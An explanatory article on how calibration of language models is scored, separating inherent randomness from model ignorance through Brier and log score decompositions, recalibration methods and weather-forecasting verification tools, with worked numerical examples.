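# Separating inherent randomness from model ignorance when scoring language model calibration

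## What do calibration, inherent randomness and model ignorance mean?

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If it rains on seven of every ten days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are calibrated. Researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the same way, by collecting a confidence for each answer and comparing these confidences with how often the answers are right. The comparison is complicated because the same probability can reflect either inherent randomness in the outcome or the model's ignorance.

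Suppose a language model gives a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads, and a 50% chance that the Swahili word "kichwa" means head rather than tail. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses this pair of examples and points out that a person might be equally unsure about both, but could easily remove the doubt about the word. Nobody can do better than 50% on the coin before the toss, so that answer deserves full marks. The answer about the word deserves less, because "kichwa" means head and a Swahili speaker would have put 100% on it. The usual scores give both answers the same mark, whereas a score that measured the model's knowledge would separate them.

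### Calibration and its scores

For a language model, the event in question is usually "this answer is correct". Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write Y = 1 for a correct answer, Y = 0 for a wrong one and c for the confidence. The model is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that it uses. In forecasting, Y records whether the event happened and c is the probability given to it; nothing else changes. The condition applies to groups of answers and never to one answer alone.

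Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. Take 100 answers in three bins:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Share of ECE |
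|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 | 70% | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
| 20 | 55% | 13 | 65% | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.095, so confidence differs from accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on average. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the proportion correct, and it keeps the sign of the gaps. Here it is 79.5% − 74% = 5.5 points. This is smaller than the ECE because the model is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the bottom one, and the two errors partly cancel.

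The ECE has known faults. Its value depends on how many bins the researcher chooses and where they begin and end, and Lin and colleagues note that these choices can change which method ranks best. A worse fault is that an uninformative forecaster can score perfectly. Replace every confidence in the table with 74%, the overall accuracy, and the ECE falls to zero, though the model now gives no hint as to which 26 answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn of this and contrast the ECE with the Brier score, which needs no bins:

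Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, 0 or 1. Lower is better. An answer of 50% costs 0.25 whichever way things turn out. The log score, also called log loss, is the other common choice:

log score = average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is again better on the log score, and an answer of 50% scores 0.69. The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. Giving a false claim a 99% probability scores 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the log score. At 99.99%, the Brier score barely changes, but the log score doubles to 9.2.

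Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that he or she really believes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes this as an incentive to give one's true belief, and for the Brier score a line of algebra shows where the incentive comes from. If an outcome occurs with probability Q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

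Q(1 − p)² + (1 − Q)p² = (p − Q)² + Q(1 − Q)

The forecaster controls only the term (p − Q)², which is zero when p equals Q. With another plausible score, the distance |p − y|, someone who believes the probability is 70% gets the best expected score by claiming 100%.

### Inherent randomness and model ignorance

The term Q(1 − Q) is the irreducible loss, the score that a forecaster who states exactly the right probability would still receive. For a fair coin it is 0.25. It comes from inherent randomness, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty: the uncertainty about an outcome that remains for the best possible predictor, given a stated body of information. Model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is the uncertainty or error that the model could remove by using that same information better or by learning more about how outcomes arise. In the formula it appears as (p − Q)². (Over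 a whole test set the ignorance divides again, which gives a proper score three parts in all.)

The true probability of an outcome depends on what information is given. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) built simulated worlds in which a fixed rule decides every outcome from a set of underlying factors, then showed language models memos that reveal only some of those factors. One memo describes a healthcare company in a contracting economy, with strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and three customers who supply 80.7% of its revenue. The same memo can fit different hidden circumstances, and across all of them the company defaults within a year 12.3% of the time. That frequency is the true conditional probability, Q, which is how often the outcome occurs among all cases that share the stated information.

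The factors in that world fully determine the outcome, so anyone who knew all of them could work it out. But for a reader who has only the memo, the best forecast is 12.3%, which has an irreducible Brier loss of 0.123 × 0.877, or about 0.108. A model that answers 40% adds (0.40 − 0.123)², or about 0.077, and this extra loss measures the model's ignorance. The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no predictions. The best guess for this memo is "no default", which is wrong 12.3% of the time. Averaging the unavoidable error rates over all memos gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach with the stated information.

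Hüllermeier and Waegeman reject the idea that the two kinds of uncertainty are absolute. In their example, two classes of object overlap when the data record only one feature, so some cases look like a toss-up, but adding a second feature separates the classes completely. There is disagreement about which information a test should use as its reference, but it has to be chosen first, because "irreducible" has no definite meaning without it.

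A model can be confident and still badly ignorant in this sense, as when it puts 99% on "kichwa" meaning tail. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by measuring ignorance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's distribution. This divergence is the log-score counterpart of (p − Q)². The expected log score equals the divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution, which is the part due to randomness. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected loss, for any loss function, into the Bayes risk, which depends only on the true probabilities, and an excess risk that comes from limited data, limited capacity or a badly specified model.

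### Where chance enters a test of a language model

Coins are rare in real tests, but chance gets in by at least five routes.

Future events are the obvious example of inherent randomness. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) test models on live questions from prediction markets, such as which team will win a basketball championship. They ask for probabilities rather than a single pick because they regard future events as "intrinsically random". A basketball game can be treated as random if the information available beforehand leaves the result open, whether or not the game is fundamentally random.

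Some questions have several valid answers. Tomov and colleagues contrast "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", whose only answer is insulin, with a question about which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible. They estimate from co-occurrence counts that answers to a request for one essential component of the fire triangle divide into fuel 36%, heat 35% and oxygen 29%. Whether this produces any unavoidable error depends on how answers are marked. If the answer key accepts all three, a model that knows the subject can always give an answer that is marked right. If the key holds one answer, drawn at random in those proportions, even a perfect model will match it at most 36% of the time. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the related example of a request to name a desert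 animal. Any correct animal will do, so there is no obvious reason for doubt, but the model's probability spreads over many candidates, which can look like doubt.

Unclear wording has a similar effect. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which names neither a sport nor a league. A model could know every champion of that year and still not know which one the user had in mind. Goloburda and colleagues produced 539 such questions by removing the context from clear ones, and human annotators confirmed that nobody could answer them without clarification. Asking the user a follow-up question would remove the uncertainty, so it is irreducible only when the model has nothing but the original wording.

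The labels, or "correct" answers, that come with a test can also be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) presents a statistical indicator for suspicious test items. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, against 3% of the rest. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments about which of two chatbot replies is better. The audit flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs, and one AI model acting as arbitrator confirmed 191 errors. Only 38 remained when three arbitrators had to agree, which suggests that many of these labels are debatable rather than plainly wrong. If 5% of the labels on a yes-or-no test were flipped at random, the best possible model would state 95% confidence and still receive a Brier score of 0.0475. Real label errors are not always random, however. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with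 Item Response Theory* traces some of them to mechanical labeling rules, and a model could in principle learn to predict the mistakes that such a rule makes.

The last route is the model's own random sampling. A language model writes by drawing each word or word fragment (a "token") from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers, or different stated probabilities, on different runs. To deal with this, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) pools five sampled forecasts for each of 965 questions. This randomness comes from the model rather than the outcome, so it is not inherent randomness as defined above, and averaging can reduce it. If a model's forecasts for a fair coin alternate between 30% and 70%, each has an expected Brier score of 0.29, while their average, 50%, scores 0.25.

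### Questions with one fixed answer

When a question is clear, its answer is settled and the answer key is right, Q is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so Q(1 − Q) is zero. There is no irreducible loss, and any error comes from the model's ignorance. Tomov and colleagues derive the same result for the log score, which in this case is −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct answer and has a minimum of zero. A model that puts 50% on insulin has a loss of 0.69, and one that puts 90% on it has a loss of 0.11.

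On a clean trivia test, therefore, the Brier and log scores already measure ignorance without any need to separate it from randomness. When a model is right on 70% of the trivia answers to which it gave 70% confidence, that frequency describes how well its knowledge covers that group of questions, because the answer to each question is fixed. Most evaluations of confidence methods for language models use questions with one right answer, as Tomov and colleagues observe, so good results on them provide little evidence about how the methods perform on forecasting or on questions with several valid answers.

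### How researchers obtain a model's confidence

Every score above needs a number for the model's confidence, and researchers get it in three main ways.

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence in words, such as "80%". This works on almost any task, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense caution that the result depends on how the prompt is phrased. It also depends on both whether the model has information about its own uncertainty and whether it puts that information into words accurately, and they caution that the result mixes the two.

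Researchers can read a model's confidence in an answer from its token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, often adjusted for length because longer answers otherwise tend to get lower probabilities. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so a model can be certain of the fact while its probability is split between phrasings. Many commercial models also do not expose these probabilities.

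They can also sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure agreement. If seven samples out of ten name the same city, the confidence is 70%. This needs no access to the model's internals, but Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that some methods for measuring uncertainty take 2 to 20 times as much computation as a normal answer, or more. Agreement can also be misleading when the outcome depends on chance. If a model predicts heads for a fair coin flip in every sample, its measured confidence is 100%, but it will be right about half the time.

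The three methods can disagree about the same model, so a calibration result applies only to the kind of confidence that the researchers measured.

### One score for two kinds of uncertainty

None of these methods gives a reason for the number. Suppose a model answers 50% on each of 100 fair coin tosses and 100 two-way questions as obscure as the one about "kichwa", and half of the outcomes in each set go each way. On both sets, the ECE is 0, the Brier score is 0.25 and the log score is 0.69. A model that knew the Swahili words could avoid all of the loss on those questions, but the loss on the coin tosses is unavoidable.

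The scores match because the formulas use only two inputs for each question, the model's confidence and which answer turned out to be right. They do not use Q, and a single outcome does not reveal it, as Dai and colleagues stress. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore write that "Standard calibration metrics treat both types the same". They add that the distinction matters in practice, because ignorance calls for looking things up or further training, while for inherent uncertainty they recommend that the model abstain. Lin and colleagues prefer that it ask the user for clarification when the request is ambiguous. A developer who sees only a Brier score of 0.25 cannot tell whether more training would lower it to zero or not at all.

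## What does a calibration score mix together?

The Brier score, like any other proper scoring rule, splits algebraically into three parts, and the ECE reflects only one of them.

### The three parts of a Brier score

Each case in a test has three probabilities. S is the model's stated probability, and Q is the true conditional probability. C is how often the outcome occurs among all cases with the same S. If a model assigns a 70% chance to a home win in each of 200 football matches and the home team wins 120 of them, C is 0.6 for every match in that group, whatever the chances in any one match. In a large test, C is also the average of Q over the group.

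For a single case the expected Brier score is (S − Q)² + Q(1 − Q), the earlier formula with S in place of p. Averaging over all cases, which the letter E stands for, gives

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The next step breaks the distance from S to Q at C. Since S − Q = (S − C) + (C − Q), squaring gives

(S − Q)² = (S − C)² + (C − Q)² + 2(S − C)(C − Q)

The last product averages to zero. Within a group of cases that share the same S, the factor S − C is the same for every case, and C − Q averages to zero because C is the average of Q. What remains is

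E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The terms on the right are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. Calibration loss arises when stated probabilities differ from the frequencies observed at those probabilities. Grouping loss arises when a model gives the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. It equals the average variance of Q among cases with the same S. Irreducible loss is the same term as in the single-case formula, averaged over the test.

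*Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) includes a small example with all three. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to four cases, of which two are certain to be positive and two have a 0.5 chance of being positive. It assigns 0.3 to four more cases, each with a 0.5 chance of being positive.

| Cases | S | C | Q | (S − C)² | (C − Q)² | Q(1 − Q) |
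|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average over all 8 | | | | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 |

The three averages add up to a Brier score of 0.25. Kull and Flach report 0.5 for the same data because they use Brier's original definition, which adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes and so doubles every figure. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) notes that both conventions are in use, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

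### From the Brier score to every proper score

The identity grew out of weather forecasting, where Allan Murphy published a related split of the Brier score in 1973. Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended this kind of split to every strictly proper score and to outcomes with more than two possible values. Bröcker also compared two forecasters, one better informed than the other, and showed that the difference in information worsens the less-informed forecaster's score by the average divergence between the two sets of frequencies. If the better-informed forecaster knows Q, this average divergence is the grouping loss, though Bröcker did not single out that case.

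Kull and Flach did. They observed that none of the existing splits referred to the loss of the best possible model, so they brought Q into the formula and proved the three-part version for all strictly proper scores. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the same result from a more general rule about information. Each time a forecaster moves from a smaller body of information to a larger one that contains it, the best achievable loss falls by an average divergence. The stated probability S is a small body of information, because it compresses everything the model was shown into one number, and the grouping loss is the price of that compression. (The rule also allows a fourth part, for facts that the model was never shown.)

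For the log score, the identity becomes

E[log score] = E[KL(C‖S)] + E[KL(Q‖C)] + H(Y | X)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, X is the information the model was given, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the true distribution. The grouping part has a helpful second reading here. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that it equals the mutual information between Y and X given S, which is how much the input still reveals about the outcome to someone who already knows the stated probability. It is zero only if the stated probability has captured everything relevant in the input.

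### Two worlds with the same score

Suppose a model states a 50% chance of a home win for every match in two football leagues. In league A, the home side has a 90% chance of winning in half of the matches and a 10% chance in the other half. In league B, the home side has a 50% chance in every match. Home teams win half of all matches in both leagues, so C is 0.5 throughout and the ECE is zero.

| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score | ECE |
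|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| World B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In world A, every stated probability differs from the true probability by 0.4, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16, and the irreducible loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use these same numbers to show that perfect calibration is compatible with a severe loss of information. A model that learned to tell strong home sides from weak ones could lower the Brier score in world A to 0.09, but no model could improve on 0.25 in world B. The log score doesn't distinguish the two worlds either, since it is 0.69 in both. In A it consists of 0.37 grouping loss and 0.33 irreducible loss (the parts are rounded), and in B it is all irreducible loss.

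The ECE is zero in both worlds because it compares S with C and never uses Q. It measures the same gap as the calibration loss, except that it averages the size of the gap rather than its square. The Brier and log scores include the other two parts, but only as a sum. In the earlier comparison, the coin tosses are world B, while the entire 0.25 for the obscure Swahili words is grouping loss.

Reporting accuracy alongside the ECE does not always reveal wrong probabilities for individual cases. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) constructs a classifier that is calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, yet gives the wrong probability for every case. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.7 to a group in which half of the cases have a true probability of 0.6 and half have 0.8. Predicting "yes" is the best guess for all of them, so accuracy cannot improve, but someone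 who wants to act only above 75% would miss every case that qualifies. The paper also describes a much wider gap, in which a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6 covers one subgroup where everyone has cancer and another where only 20% do.

The share of a model's error that counts as calibration loss depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is a joint property of a confidence measure and a set of questions. Suppose that three quarters of the matches in world A now have the strong home side. Home teams then win 70% of the time, and the model that always says 50% has an ECE of 0.2. Its calibration loss is 0.04 and its grouping loss is 0.12. These still add up to 0.16, because every forecast is as far from the true probability as before.

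### How wrong a model is and how unsure it is

Calibration loss and grouping loss add up to E[(S − Q)²], the average squared difference between the stated probability S and the correct probability Q. Kull and Flach call this sum the epistemic loss. It is the model ignorance described in the previous section, averaged over a test set.

Excess loss can't be split into calibration loss and grouping loss for a single case. A model that gave the healthcare company in *ProbabilityBench* a 40% chance of default, when the true probability was 12.3%, had an excess loss of 0.077. If 12.3% of all the companies it gave 40% defaulted, the excess would be calibration loss, and a simple correction would remove it. But if riskier companies also received 40%, and 40% of the whole group defaulted, the same excess would be grouping loss, and the ECE would not reflect it.

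Epistemic loss measures how wrong a model's forecasts are, so calculating it requires both S and Q. Expressed uncertainty can be calculated from the model's output alone, for example as S(1 − S). In world B, a model that always forecasts 50% has the maximum expressed uncertainty, 0.25, but zero epistemic loss. If it forecast 99% for every match instead, its expressed uncertainty would fall to 0.01 and its epistemic loss would rise to 0.24. In world A, the constant 50% forecast also has an expressed uncertainty of 0.25, but its epistemic loss is 0.16.

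This difference helps explain why calibration gets so much attention. Silva Filho and colleagues consider it unrealistic to work on epistemic loss directly, since Q is normally unknown. They observe that calibration loss is easy to interpret and can be estimated with enough data.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Many a model becomes better calibrated if a developer adjusts its probabilities after training. The developer collects the model's answers to a separate set of questions and fits a function that turns each stated probability into a corrected one. Temperature scaling, for instance, uses a single number to make all probabilities more or less extreme. Isotonic regression fits the best function that never reverses the order of two probabilities.

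The ideal correction replaces each S with its C, which removes the calibration loss completely. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses this to define calibration error as the loss that the best possible adjustment removes. The rest is grouping loss plus irreducible loss. In Kull and Flach's example, changing 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.219. No function of the stated probability can lower it further, because the two certain cases and two of the toss-ups all have a stated probability of 0.9, so any such function gives them the same value.

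Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, give an example for language models. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, 80% of the answers are right, and the wrong ones are all on questions where it confuses minutes with hours. Lowering the stated confidence to 80% brings the ECE to zero but only reduces the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is grouping loss, because anyone who looked at the questions could predict which answers would be wrong.

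Keeping the original order can add further error. Suppose a model's 60% answers are right 80% of the time and its equally numerous 80% answers are right 60% of the time. An order-preserving function cannot swap them, so at best it gives both groups 70%, which adds 0.01 to the Brier score. Dey and colleagues call this the pooling gap.

Crude recalibration can make a model worse while improving its ECE. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced a popular image classifier's confidence in every prediction with a constant, its average accuracy on 10,000 separate images. On 40,000 test images, the ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18 percentage points, compared with 2.59 for temperature scaling. Accuracy stayed at 85.14%, but the Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275 and the log score more than doubled. The constant merged predictions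 that previously had different confidences, so grouping loss went up. They also spread the leftover probability evenly over all the other image classes, which threw away more information. They list several influential papers that report or emphasize only accuracy and calibration error, and the constant would have looked like the best method by those two measures.

Language models produce milder versions of this. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares confidence scores for deciding when to act on a model's answer. One method, which asks a language model to judge the answers, tied for the lowest ECE (0.07) by keeping its scores close to the overall proportion of correct answers. Its resolution, which is how much outcome frequencies vary across stated probabilities, was less than half that of a competing method. On a fixed test, lower resolution means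 higher grouping loss.

To reduce grouping loss, a developer needs information that the stated probability lacks. For example, they can recalibrate separately for different kinds of questions or train a new predictor on the model's internal activations. Berta and colleagues instead suggest choosing the version of the model from training that has the lowest loss after recalibration, then recalibrating it. They found that calibration loss and the remaining loss reach their lowest points at different times during training, so stopping when the total is lowest minimizes neither.

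Even a real improvement in the score can be useless for a particular decision. Dey and colleagues considered a rule that accepts answers with at least 90% confidence and sends the rest to a reviewer. On a set of mathematics problems, switching to an adapted version of one model's confidence cut the share of accepted answers from 73% to zero, because the highest confidence fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516.

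### Grouping loss in trained networks

Perez-Lebel and colleagues provided the first evidence of grouping loss in pre-trained networks. Their method takes predictions with similar confidence, divides them into regions of similar inputs, and checks whether accuracy differs between regions. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss because the method doesn't detect differences within a region.

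They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The classifiers showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most showed a substantial amount on a version made up of paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions. Digitally corrupted images produced similar effects. Isotonic regression did not remove the grouping loss. After this correction, one network, ConvNeXt, looked calibrated but was strongly overconfident on some kinds of images and underconfident on others, and its grouping loss was larger than its calibration loss. Another network, ViT, had slightly better accuracy and less grouping loss, so accuracy alone does not determine how much grouping loss a network has.

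The same paper also tests BART, an early language model, on deciding whether a question belongs to a given topic. Grouping loss appeared on five topics missing from BART's training data, with no evidence of it on the five topics BART had trained on. Both experiments suggest that grouping loss grows when the test data differs from the training data. However, a lower bound near zero does not prove that grouping loss is absent on familiar data.

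Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, made the first such measurements on models that generate text. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth years of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence closely matched accuracy. When they divided the people by nationality, confidence still matched accuracy reasonably well for Americans and the French, but was badly off for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. Recalibrating each group separately improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss.

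Their estimates of the grouping loss were nevertheless small. For Mistral's answers about birth years, the Brier score was 0.114 on the doubled scale, with a calibration loss of 0.013 and a grouping loss of at least 0.002. That leaves about 0.1 unexplained. A birth year is a settled fact, so if the answers were marked correctly, almost none of this remainder should be irreducible loss, and nearly all of it must be grouping loss that the method did not detect. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan have since introduced estimators that make better use of limited data (*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, 2026).

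Dey and colleagues measured how much worse a richer predictor scores when it is restricted to the model's original confidence. They trained predictors on the answer probabilities and internal activations of four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, then reduced each predictor to an order-preserving function of the model's own confidence. On 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, this raised the Brier score, where higher is worse, by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. On 1,172 science exam questions, only one model showed a clear loss, of 0.010. The internal activations and answer probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were wrong that the confidence number left out. The four models have at most about 7 billion parameters, so the amounts may differ for the much larger models now in use.

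## What did weather forecasters work out about this?

Meteorologists have scored probability forecasts with the Brier score since Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950. They seldom know the true probability Q, so they use stated probabilities and outcomes to tell whether a forecaster makes systematic mistakes and how informative the forecasts are. Determining how much of the remaining error comes from the weather's inherent randomness is much harder.

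### Murphy's decomposition

Murphy's 1973 decomposition compares forecasts with the base rate, B, which is the proportion of all cases in which the event happened. Meteorologists call this long-run average the climatology. With S, C and Y as before,

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] − E[(C − B)²] + B(1 − B)

The Murphy decomposition splits a forecast score into calibration loss, resolution and outcome variance. Resolution is how far the outcome frequencies at different stated probabilities spread around the base rate, and more of it improves the score. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, interprets calibration as freedom from systematic mistakes and resolution as the information content of the forecasts.

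Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, obtains the terms by comparing the scores of the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and forecasts that always give the base rate. The calibration loss is how much recalibration improves the score. The resolution is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the base rate, and the outcome variance is the score of the base-rate forecasts.

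In the two football leagues of the previous section, home teams have either a 90% or a 10% chance of winning (world A) or always a 50% chance (world B). The decomposition gives:

| World | Forecaster | Calibration loss | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A | Perfect (says 90% or 10%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| B | Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
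| B | Perfect (also says 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The outcome variance is 0.25 in both worlds, although matches are much harder to predict in world B. Murphy called this term "uncertainty", but it depends only on the base rate, so it cannot measure inherent randomness. The law of total variance shows what it contains:

B(1 − B) = E[(Q − B)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The first part is the highest resolution any forecaster could reach with the stated information, and the second is the irreducible loss. The outcome variance is therefore 0.16 + 0.09 in world A and 0 + 0.25 in world B. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses the same law, with the stated probability in place of Q, to derive Murphy's last two terms.

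The grouping loss equals the highest attainable resolution minus the forecaster's actual resolution. Outcome variance minus actual resolution equals grouping loss plus irreducible loss. Murphy's decomposition does not need Q because it never separates these two losses.

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, calls the outcome variance "irreducible uncertainty", *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) calls it "irreducible base-rate variance", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also calls it "irreducible". No forecaster can change this variance, but resolution can offset it in the score. In world A, the outcome variance is 0.25, but the perfect forecaster scores 0.09.

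Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score labels the outcome variance "uncertainty", which is most misleading for questions with settled answers. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) applies the decomposition to how well four language models recall facts. Their overall Brier scores range from 0.085 for GPT-5.5 to 0.139 for Sonnet 4.6. If the answer key is correct, none of the loss on settled facts is irreducible, because a model that knew every answer would have resolution equal to the full outcome variance.

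Low resolution, too, can come from either inherent randomness or the forecaster's ignorance. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in US professional forecasters' predictions of inflation and economic growth. The predictions were much worse for the next quarter than for the current one because they lacked resolution. They still beat simple statistical models, which Pohle takes as a hint that the problem is inherently difficult. But beating simple models doesn't show that the forecasters had reached the limit of what could be predicted, and someone with better information might have had more resolution.

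### Skill scores

A Brier score of 0.09 is good for an event that happens half the time. For an event that happens 10% of the time it is worthless, because anyone who always says 10% gets the same score. Meteorologists therefore report a skill score, which is the proportional improvement over a reference forecast. With the base rate as the reference,

skill = 1 − (Brier score / outcome variance) = (resolution − calibration loss) / outcome variance

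Skill is 1 for a forecaster who is certain and right every time, 0 for one who scores the same as always forecasting the base rate, and negative for one who scores worse. The perfect forecaster has a skill of 0.64 in world A and 0 in world B. A skill of 0 can therefore mean either that the forecaster has no useful information beyond the base rate or that no forecaster could do better.

A reference forecast that uses the base rate of the test cases has a small unfair advantage, because nobody knew that rate in advance.

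### Reliability diagrams and the CORP method

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and overconfident forecasts form a flatter curve. Like the ECE, the diagram usually relies on bins and can change with the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, which produced drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 or 11 equal bins.

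Doing without bins fails if every stated probability is different, because each case then forms its own group and C is just that case's outcome, 0 or 1. The calibration loss then equals the Brier score, and the resolution equals the outcome variance, even for a perfect forecaster. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) call such decompositions degenerate.

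Dimitriadis and colleagues' method, CORP, determines the bins from the data through isotonic regression, which preserves the order of the forecasts. The procedure sorts the cases by stated probability and starts with each case in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher outcome frequency than the next group up, the procedure merges the two and computes their combined frequency. It stops when the frequencies never fall from one group to the next. For example, if forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90% have outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the second and third cases are out of order, so they merge into a bin with a frequency of 50%. The other cases stay as they are.

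At Niamey, CORP found that rain fell on 12.5% of the days to which the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gave chances between 17% and 38%. For chances between 40% and 81%, the frequency was 48.1%. CORP also yields an exact decomposition whose terms are never negative, and these terms agree with Murphy's whenever the forecasts take a limited set of values and the frequencies already rise in order. For the four forecasting methods at Niamey, with the skill scores worked out from the other columns, it gives:

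| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration loss | Resolution | Outcome variance | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 | −0.09 |
| Climatology from past data | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 | 0.04 |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 | 0.05 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.16 |

The world-leading ensemble scored worse than the base rate because of its calibration loss, although it had more resolution than two of the methods that beat it. Recalibration could in principle have lowered its score to 0.200. The statistical forecast would score 0.189 after recalibration, but the table doesn't show how much of that score comes from randomness in West African rain and how much comes from missing knowledge.

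Researchers have begun to use similar tools on language models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) draws reliability diagrams with a smoothed curve instead of bins, though researchers still have to choose how much to smooth. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses isotonic regression to correct the confidence that three models stated on seven datasets. The ECE fell in 19 of the 21 model-dataset combinations, in one case from 0.549 to 0.021. In the other two, it was already below 0.015 and rose slightly.

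### Why a perfect forecaster can look miscalibrated

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of heads on each of ten fair coin tosses. The forecasts are perfect, but ten tosses usually don't produce exactly five heads. The forecaster's ECE, which here is the gap between the forecast and the frequency of heads, averages about 12 percentage points. With 100 tosses it would still average about 4 points.

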